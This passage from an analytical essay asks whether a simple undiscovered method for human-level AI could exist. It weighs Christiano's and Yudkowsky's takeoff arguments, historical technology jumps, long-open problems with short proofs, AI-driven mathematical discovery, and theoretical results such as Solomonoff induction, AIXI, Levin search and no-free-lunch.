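Partial success also counts for more in AI. The best algorithms for 3SAT, a restricted but still NP-complete form of SAT, take about 1.3ⁿ steps. For 100 variables that is 250 billion steps, which a fast computer can do in minutes, whereas trying all combinations would take trillions of years. For 300 variables it is about 10³⁴ steps, which is too many for any computer. This improvement does not show that P equals NP, because that would require an algorithm that takes polynomial time on every input. But an AI system that does 90% of an office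 job is much closer to doing the whole job than one that does 10%.

AI also has no counterpart to the proven barriers in P versus NP. The proven limits of the perceptron and of resolution each applied to one method, and researchers got past both with short additions. Some people claim to have proved that learning human-like AI is computationally intractable, but experts have not accepted this as a barrier.

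The lack of reductions in AI weakens the comparison even more. Harrow notes that before anyone understood NP-completeness, thousands of people in unrelated fields were trying to solve 3SAT quickly without knowing it. An engineer who failed to find a fast way of designing circuits was testing the same hypothesis as an economist who failed at pricing auctions, so their failures form a strong pattern. In AI, the failures of GPS and Cyc had different causes, and no theorem links them.

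Researchers once hoped for something similar. They call a task "AI-complete" if they suspect that solving it would require solving all of intelligence, and translation was a standard example. Computers now translate ordinary text well enough for most purposes, yet they still have the faults that Hassabis listed. AI-completeness was a hunch, and it seems to have been wrong for translation.

The first comparison is left mainly with the argument that Lipton called weak and a version of the argument about industry. Practitioners usually had a working method for primes or linear programs before theorists could explain it. If an efficient simple method for AI were easy to find, one might expect somebody to have a crude version working by now. The lack of one is mild evidence against the third position and fits the second, since neural networks worked long before anyone understood why. Byrnes can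 answer that a brain-like system would look useless until late in its development.

The second comparison holds up better because it separates whether something exists from whether people can find it. Complexity theorists can keep believing P ≠ NP without a proof because they know why their techniques fail. People who believe in an undiscovered simple method need a comparable explanation for why nobody has found it. They might say that computers were too slow to test the right idea, or that too few people were looking. The history of other late discoveries can help show whether such explanations are plausible.

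## Whether someone would have found it already

One objection to the idea of an undiscovered simple method for human-level AI is that somebody would have found it by now. Such a method would be worth an enormous amount of money, and tens of thousands of people already work on making AI better. Byrnes answers this objection in *Foom & Doom 1* and associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback.

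### Christiano's argument

Christiano made the case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and defended it against Yudkowsky in a written conversation that MIRI (2021) published. They were arguing about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as Hanson's successor in that debate. Applied to an undiscovered simple method, his argument has four steps:

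1. New technology rarely works well at first. Before anyone builds a version that transforms the world, someone could build a slightly worse version for less money.
2. If the finished version is worth trillions, the worse one is worth a great deal too, so somebody will build it as soon as it pays.
3. Its success attracts competitors, who use up the easy improvements. After that, progress comes in small, frequent steps.
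4. Large jumps should therefore happen mostly in fields that few people have tried to improve.

Christiano uses the board game Go as an example of such a field. Since 1980, Go programs had improved by about one stone (a step on the game's handicap scale) a year. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and Christiano's best guess is that its successors ended up about ten years ahead of the old trend. He thinks this happened because Go had received so little investment. DeepMind put a large team on a problem that programmers had mostly worked on alone.

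AI as a whole is no longer neglected. By the same reasoning, a shortcut could easily have gone unnoticed in 1990, but an undiscovered one becomes less plausible as companies spend more on research. A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that developers would probably combine an early, weak version of a new method with language models, so it would show up as a modest improvement to existing products long before it could do anything spectacular by itself.

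Yudkowsky disputes the second step, arguing that a prototype can contain 95% of the ideas and deliver almost none of the value. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, each splitting atom causes some average number of others to split. If that number is 0.999, then after 10,000 rounds the reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000. If it is 1.001, the reaction has grown by about the same factor. He says an almost-critical reactor existed only an hour before the first critical one.

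Yudkowsky also doubts that spending money on a field ensures that every promising approach gets tried. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, almost all spending on transport went to other machines. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any of that money went to programs like it. He thinks breakthroughs often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". This is a good reply to the argument that someone would have found a simple method already, because most of the money in AI now goes into scaling and refining the known method.

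Two forecasts that Christiano made in the conversation can now be checked. He guessed that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex would soon earn up to $10 million a year and then double its income every year. Starting from 2022, that gives about $160 million for 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its rival product, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Coding assistants improved through many versions, as he expected, but their value grew much faster than he forecast.

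He also expected competition to shrink NVIDIA's large profit margin on AI chips. Fortune reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $96 billion. Rivals had known for years how much they could gain by catching up. This is some evidence that a very large opportunity can remain open for a while despite competition, though rivals already knew how such chips work and weren't missing a secret idea.

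### Byrnes's examples

Byrnes concedes that history supports the objection, since hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years after people could have made them. He offers a few exceptions, some of which fit much better than others.

The wheeled suitcase is the weakest example, because the idea was known but nobody was selling it. Bernard Sadow applied for his patent in 1970, after people had walked on the Moon. But Katrine Marçal's *Mother of Invention* (2021) describes how inventors had put wheels on luggage decades earlier, while manufacturers assumed that men would rather carry their bags.

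Small improvements can undoubtedly go unnoticed. The torpedo bat, which puts more of the wood where a baseball player usually hits the ball, is better than an ordinary bat, though probably only slightly. Teams pay hitters enormous salaries, and a carpenter could have made such a bat a century ago, but it only became famous in March 2025, when the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game. Aaron Judge hit three of those with an ordinary bat.

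Bitcoin fits much better. The 2008 paper that introduced it is nine pages long. Digital signatures dated from the 1970s, chains of time-stamped records from 1991, and the kind of computing puzzle it relies on from the 1990s, so somebody could have combined them about ten years sooner. Yudkowsky also cites Bitcoin against Christiano, since no earlier currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas carried even a tenth of its traffic. But only a small circle of enthusiasts was trying to create digital money without a central operator, and few people imagined it would be worth a trillion dollars, whereas companies have no doubt about the value of AI.

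Byrnes's list also includes nuclear chain reactions. He anticipates the reply that their discovery depended on earlier advances in nuclear physics, and answers that AI may also depend on some understanding we don't yet have. That is possible, but it changes the claim. If a necessary piece was missing, researchers couldn't have found the method earlier, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

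Mathematicians have searched hard for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and a $1 million prize has been offered for one since 2000. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that he didn't know why nobody had solved it and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, the search took 167 years and ended with the help of a machine. Byrnes makes a similar point about causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, where people were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

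But Christiano's argument depends on early versions being worth money, and half-working AI earns billions. Half a proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns nothing, so the argument doesn't imply that somebody should have proved the hypothesis by 1950. None of Byrnes's examples combines an obvious, large financial reward with many searchers and a crude version that would already have made money.

### How often technology jumps

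Examples chosen by one side of a debate can't show how common such cases are. AI Impacts tried to find out in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It collected inventions that might have caused sudden progress, chose ways to measure each one, and compared every new record with the earlier trend.

They measured jumps in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

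Across 38 trends they found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message |
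| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest temperature for superconductivity |

Only a few of these came from a new idea about how the world works, while several came from somebody deciding to spend a lot of money on something unusual. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

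Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before one could fly far enough to set the record for crossing the Atlantic. It was about four times as fast as the best ships. Anyone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

How often large jumps occurred also depended on what was measured. Of 16 trends in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had at least one large jump, while none of the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job had any. These counts include jumps that weren't robust. The pattern supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress wherever people are directly trying to improve what is being measured. AI Impacts also found no jump of even ten years in computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition error rates when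 AlexNet appeared.

On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 7% chance of such a jump in seventy years. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They had no formal procedure for choosing cases, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that perhaps four would meet the stricter standard.

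These figures measure sudden progress, which is not quite the same as finding a simple idea that people missed. A big budget can produce a jump without any new idea, and a new idea can start out barely better than the old ones, as the transformer probably did. The figures are therefore better evidence against the sudden breakthrough Byrnes describes than against an undiscovered method that takes years to become useful.

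Superconductors are the most encouraging case for Byrnes. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists had looked for warmer ones since 1911, and the record had been stuck at about 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. Many understood the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at around 30 degrees in a ceramic, a type of material few people had thought worth testing. A year later a related ceramic worked above 90. School classes were soon making it by grinding a few powders together and baking them.

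Here, people had searched for a long time, success was obviously valuable and the recipe was short. French chemists had made similar ceramics a few years earlier without testing them for superconductivity. Christiano could point out that the weaker version came first, but it preceded the stronger one by only about a year.

### Problems with short answers

Mathematics provides a larger sample of long searches. In 2014 the same research group recorded when mathematicians had proposed and settled the conjectures it found on Wikipedia, and it updated the list in 2020. The data fit a model in which half of the conjectures are still open after about 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year.

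If the same rate applied to a simple method for AI, researchers would have had only a 34% chance of finding it in seventy years. Someone who thought in 1956 that there was a 50% chance such a method existed would now put that chance at about 40%, and the chance of finding it in the next ten years at slightly over 2%.

Wikipedia's list leaves out most easy conjectures, because a problem solved within a month rarely gets a name. The half-life of all conjectures must therefore be much shorter than that of the listed ones. Also, almost every conjecture has a proof or a refutation to find, but a simple method for AI may not exist.

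A problem can stay open for decades even if its answer is short. In 1992, Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy posed the sensitivity conjecture, which is about rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. A rule's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs in any one list that would each flip the output if changed alone. According to the conjecture, rules with low sensitivity are also simple by several other standard measures.

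Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial showed that it would follow from a statement about cubes. Colour more than half the corners of a cube with n dimensions. Some coloured corner must then have many coloured neighbours. In 2019 Hao Huang of Emory University proved that one always has at least √n of them, as follows:

1. Make a table with a row and a column for every corner. Put 1 or −1 where an edge joins two corners, and 0 everywhere else. Huang found a way to choose the signs so that multiplying the table by itself gives n along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
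2. Every such table has eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches certain lists of numbers. Here half of them are √n and half are −√n.
3. Delete the rows and columns of the uncoloured corners. Since more than half of the corners remain, a nineteenth-century theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at least √n.
4. The largest eigenvalue can't be greater than the largest number of non-zero entries in any row. Those entries are a corner's coloured neighbours, so some corner has at least √n of them.

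The argument takes about two pages, and Donald Knuth shortened it to one. It uses tools much older than the conjecture, so a mathematician could have written it in 1992. Leading theorists had worked on the problem for 27 years, and Huang had thought about it on and off for seven.

This shows that a short answer can be hard to find, but not that long-open problems usually have short answers. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to find, fills over a hundred pages.

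### Experts who said no

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, gave a speech in Leicester. The next day's *Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was annoyed. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Szilard was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of the chain reaction. If an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process would keep itself going. The story depends mostly on Szilard's later memories, but he did apply for a patent on the idea in 1934.

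Rutherford had good reasons for what he said. He was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one, which uses far more energy than it releases because so few of the particles hit a nucleus. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously in private and advised a senior official to keep an eye on it.

Szilard knew the principle but not which element would work. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split atoms without noticing. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence at the end of 1938, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago started its chain reaction in December 1942. So some of the world's best physicists missed a very important discovery for four years,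 although they were already doing the right experiment.

Yudkowsky uses such cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. In Rhodes's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that even the people about to make a breakthrough may think it is far away, and outsiders will know even less.

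These stories are misleading because people remember them for the experts' mistakes. Suppose experts dismiss a hundred hopes and five come true within ten years, so 95% of the dismissals were correct. Those five become famous, and anyone who knows only the famous cases will think that dismissal is a good sign.

Mistaken confidence in success also gets less attention. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who led Britain's atomic research centre, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved nuclear fusion. His team withdrew the claim within months, and there are still no fusion power stations.

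The anecdotes support Yudkowsky's main point, because a few cases are enough to show that expert pessimism doesn't rule out success within a few years. They can't show that success is likely, and neither can Byrnes's examples or the sensitivity conjecture, which are memorable because someone eventually succeeded.

The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out simple ideas that nobody has found yet, and those are the cases that would help Byrnes most. Even if we count how often people found a simple idea late, we won't know how many they are still missing.

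### Machines join the search

Until recently, only people did the searching. AI systems now do a good deal of it in mathematics, and their results give some evidence about what people had missed.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 of those listed as open. Of about 200 answers that experts could clearly grade, roughly two-thirds were fundamentally wrong, and many of the correct ones answered a trivial reading of the question. Of the 13 useful results, eight were existing solutions that the system found in the literature, and five appeared to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

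That goes against the assumption that somebody would have looked. These problems came from one of the most famous mathematicians of the century, yet a few had solutions that were already in print or that nobody had bothered to find. This wouldn't surprise Christiano, since nobody expected to make a fortune from solving them.

Epoch AI keeps a harder collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. In March 2026 it confirmed that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of them, about a kind of network called a hypergraph. Epoch AI then tested other companies' best models, and several also solved it. Several systems apparently became able to solve the problem at about the same time, as Christiano's view predicts.

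The scale has since increased. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many of them include proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended, so a person still has to. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without such a proof may contain errors. The Next Web reports that one of the most striking results, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects, didn't follow the standard procedure. Mathematicians will need a long time to read all the manuscripts, and until they have, the total reflects how much the model can write more than how much it has discovered.

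Researchers also search automatically for better algorithms, including learning algorithms. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model generates changes to a program, another program runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

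Searches for the learning method itself are older. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google reported a search that started with empty programs and built them up from basic mathematical operations through random changes and selection. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an automated search that found a reinforcement learning rule that beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. However, the rule is itself a trained network full of numbers, so it is too long to count as a simple method.

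All of these searches need a quick way to score candidates, which for learning algorithms usually means a small experiment. Such a test would probably have ruled out the transformer in the 1990s, and it could rule out Byrnes's brain-like system now.

AI companies report that their models do a growing share of their research. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adds to its own software. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

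An outside test was less encouraging. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the two papers rejected both results. Finding a new paradigm is more open-ended than answering either question.

Another ten years without anyone finding a simple method should lower a 40% estimate that one exists to about 6% if automated researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding it, but only to about 38% if they would have had a 10% chance.

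That chance depends on what people tell the machines to look for. If companies use them mainly to make language models cheaper and better, ten more years without a new method will be weak evidence that none exists. The evidence would be much stronger if companies tried thousands of unfamiliar learning methods, tested the promising ones at large scale and kept going after poor early results. Outsiders would also need to know that this had happened, because a company that found such a method might not announce it.

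## How simple a general method can be in theory

Since the 1960s, theorists have described several general methods that, like the search through all possible programs, can be written on a page but need impractical amounts of computing power. They have proved that with enough computing power, these methods would do about as well as any program could. They have also proved limits on how simple a general method can be, which people sometimes take as evidence that no shortcut exists.

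### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth meeting, published a general theory of prediction in 1964. Suppose someone has seen the bits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, considers every possible program that prints bits:

1. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
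2. Discard every program whose output doesn't start with the bits seen so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, do the same for 1, and predict the bit with the larger total.

Suppose the program "print 01 forever" takes 10 bits and "print 01 five times, then only 1s" takes 20. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the method predicts 0. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

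If a program of K bits produces the sequence, the method makes at most K mistakes. With a suitable way of writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 2^−m is left after m mistakes. But the method never discards the program that produces the sequence, so that program's weight of 2^−K always remains. This means m can't be larger than K. A sequence from a 1,000-bit program causes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it goes on forever.

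No computer can carry out the method exactly, because of step 3. Some programs run for a very long time before printing the next bit, others never print another, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can always tell these apart. The method becomes computable if every program gets only T steps, but then it takes about T × 2ᵀ steps, according to *Computation complexity of AGI design*. For T = 100, too few steps for a program to do anything interesting, that is already about 10³².

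### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this idea from predicting to acting. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards and chooses actions to get as much total reward as possible. It rates each plan by this sum:

V(plan) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) × R(plan, q)

Here q is any program that could have produced everything AIXI has observed so far, L(q) is its length, and R(plan, q) is the total reward the plan would earn if q were the real environment. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, discards the programs that are inconsistent with what it observes next, and calculates again.

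In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as average performance across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it uses the same weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

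AIXI also depends on the choice of programming language, which determines which programs are short. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make AIXI repeat a useless routine forever, because the weights lead it to treat any other action as almost certain to end all rewards. So even with unlimited computing power, AIXI needs a suitable language as well as its one-line formula.

Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI cannot be computed. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per action. He proved that it does at least as well as any such program whose performance can be proved, but it needs about t × 2ˡ steps per action. In the discussion under *Computation complexity of AGI design*, one commenter claims that a few hundred lines of C could implement the best general agent. The poster replies that such an agent would match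 a brain only with a slowdown of 2ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of a program that emulates a brain. Another participant disputes this factor. If the poster is right and the program is as long as the human genome, the factor has about 1.8 billion digits.

Researchers have built rough approximations. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published one that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of *Pac-Man* without being given the rules, though specialized programs had played such games for decades.

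### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin described universal search in a short paper in 1973. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The search runs every possible program in turns, so that it doesn't get stuck on one that never stops, and gives a program of L bits a 2^−L share of the computer's time. It checks every answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

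If some program of L bits would solve the problem in t steps, the search needs at most about 2ᴸ × t steps, plus the time for checking. The table assumes that the right program would take one microsecond by itself:

| Length of the program | As ordinary text | Slowdown | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 or 3 characters | 1 million | 1 second |
| 100 bits | 12 characters | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |
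| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years |

These longer times are too long to be practical, but the slowdown depends only on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. A program that sorts a list has the same length whether the list contains ten names or ten million. Complexity theorists ignore such constant factors, so by their standards Levin search is about as fast as the best possible program.

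This has a consequence for P versus NP, which a commenter on Aaronson's 2006 list set as an exercise. If P = NP, some program finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. Levin search then does so too, because a polynomial multiplied by a constant is still a polynomial. So if P = NP, researchers have had a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete search problems since 1973 without knowing that it runs in polynomial time. Even then, if the program it has to find is 1,000 bits long, the constant makes the search too slow to use.

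The search never stops if a formula has no solution, so it can't output "no". Another comment describes a version that can. This version relies on a program only if that program supplies a proof that every earlier program on the list fails. If P = NP, it gives the correct answer for all but a finite number of formulas.

Levin search also gives a measure of how hard something is to find, called Levin complexity. It is the smallest value, among all programs that produce the thing, of the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that a human-level AI has high Levin complexity, and concludes that designing one is intractable. That holds for blind search, but people don't design programs blindly. Karpathy wrote his 200 lines of Python even though a blind search for them would have a slowdown of about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. This estimate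 assumes that the lines average 30 characters and that each character carries about one bit of information, for a total of 6,000 bits.

In the early 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of Levin search that reuses parts of its earlier solutions. It found a general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi that worked for up to 30 disks. Solving the 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

### Legg's theorem

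Solomonoff induction is an elegant and general method of prediction, but it can't run on a computer. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no predictor that can run on a computer is both as elegant and as general.

In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. The theorem is that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or the predictor.

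The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor and build a sequence to defeat it. Run the predictor, write down the opposite of its prediction as the next bit, and repeat. It gets every bit wrong.
2. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its output. It is therefore at most c bits longer than the predictor.
3. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor must then have a complexity of at least n − c.

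For example, take a predictor that starts with 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the last bit. The simple alternating sequence 101010… makes every prediction wrong. Solomonoff induction is exempt from the theorem only because no program can compute its predictions and flip them to generate such a sequence.

The theorem shows that a very general predictor must be very long, however much data and computing power it has. This supports Minsky and Lenat less than it seems to, because the theorem limits only the predictor's length before it sees any data. A few lines of code can learn any repeating sequence, even one that repeats a block of a million random bits. Once the program has learned it, its memory holds a million bits that came from the sequence rather than the code. The same happens when a short training program produces a language model.

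Legg's other results weaken the objection further. He proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, apart from finitely many bits at the start. Hardly any sequence that people will ever meet takes longer. To predict bit 101, his predictor runs all programs of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total, so it is useless in practice. But his proof shows that the sequences that only a long predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute.

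The theorem matters more when complexity includes running time. Legg notes that it still holds then, because flipping each predicted bit takes almost no computation. So every predictor that is practical to run fails on some sequence that takes hardly more computation to generate than the predictor itself uses. That rules out a practical method that learns every sequence that is practical to generate. It doesn't rule out a method for human-level AI, because people would fail on such sequences too. Few things in the world simulate the person predicting them and then do the opposite, although a good poker player does something close to that.

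Legg also showed that beyond a certain n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose such proofs existed for every n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print the predictor. The program would contain only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the theorem that no such predictor has one. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of language. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Researchers arrived at large language models in roughly that way.

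### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method is better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. He and William Macready proved a similar result for methods that search for the best solution to a problem, and these results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

A small example shows why they hold. Suppose a picture has three pixels, each black or white. There are eight such pictures, and a rule labels each one 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of seven pictures and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit the seven labels, and they disagree about the last picture. If both rules are equally likely, any learner, including a neural network, has the same 50% chance of being right as a coin flip.

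No simple method can therefore work on every conceivable problem, but almost all conceivable problems are noise. Fewer than one rule in a thousand can have a description even ten bits shorter than the complete list of its labels, because there are too few short descriptions. Even people could learn the other rules only by memorizing every case, so brains would be useless if the real world were a random choice from all possible rules.

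*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey from 2021, lists the theorems and their known exceptions in a table of limits on AI. One exception covers programs that improve by competing with each other, where some methods are better on average than others. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way.

A learner needs some built-in preference for certain patterns over others, called an inductive bias. The theorems don't specify how long a description of that bias must be. Solomonoff's bias, a preference for shorter programs, can be stated in one line. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that neural networks also tend to be biased toward simple patterns, and that networks designed for images could find regularities in very different kinds of data. So one fairly simple bias may be useful across many kinds of problems, though their experiments don't show that it is enough for human-level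 AI.

### The claim that learning human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) challenge learning as a route to human-level AI more directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and conclude that any AI built within the next few decades will at best be a "decoy".

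"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. Each situation is a string of n bits and has a set of behaviours that count as human-like. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance, by a margin of at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, n = 100 and d = 2, the program needs to pick the human-like one only 50.01% of the time. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time it runs.

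The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides samples of inputs with one-bit answers and promises that one of two things is true: either a fast program of at most k bits gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. The problem is to tell which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, assuming a widely believed conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

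1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and treat its inputs as situations and its answers as behaviours.
3. Run her method on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so her method can't exist.

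They argue that real engineers have messier data and a harder task, so the result is a lower limit on the actual difficulty. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece can't avoid the problem, because assembling the pieces would be just as intractable.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between steps 1 and 2. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any examples that a fast program can generate. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on many of those other examples. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, which computer scientists already knew.

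He tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although AlexNet learned to do this well in 2012. It would even show that nobody can train a program to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could object that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so their behaviour contains the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy answers that people do complicated procedures with pen and paper, and the examples become much easier to learn if they include the written steps. Without the steps or the secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict an encrypted message. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that no inductive bias makes that behaviour learnable.

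His reply seems to refute the proof, though he acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour is learnable. The formal task also differs from human-level AI as Davidson defines it, because a system can do people's work without behaving like them. AlphaZero, for example, often plays chess moves that no person would.

The disagreement continued in 2026, when the journal that had published the original claim printed Guerzhoy's reply, and van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Guerzhoy then sorted the common arguments against language models by the kind of limit they imply, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He found that a surprising number amount to a claim that language models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, most people who make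 these arguments don't offer a proof.

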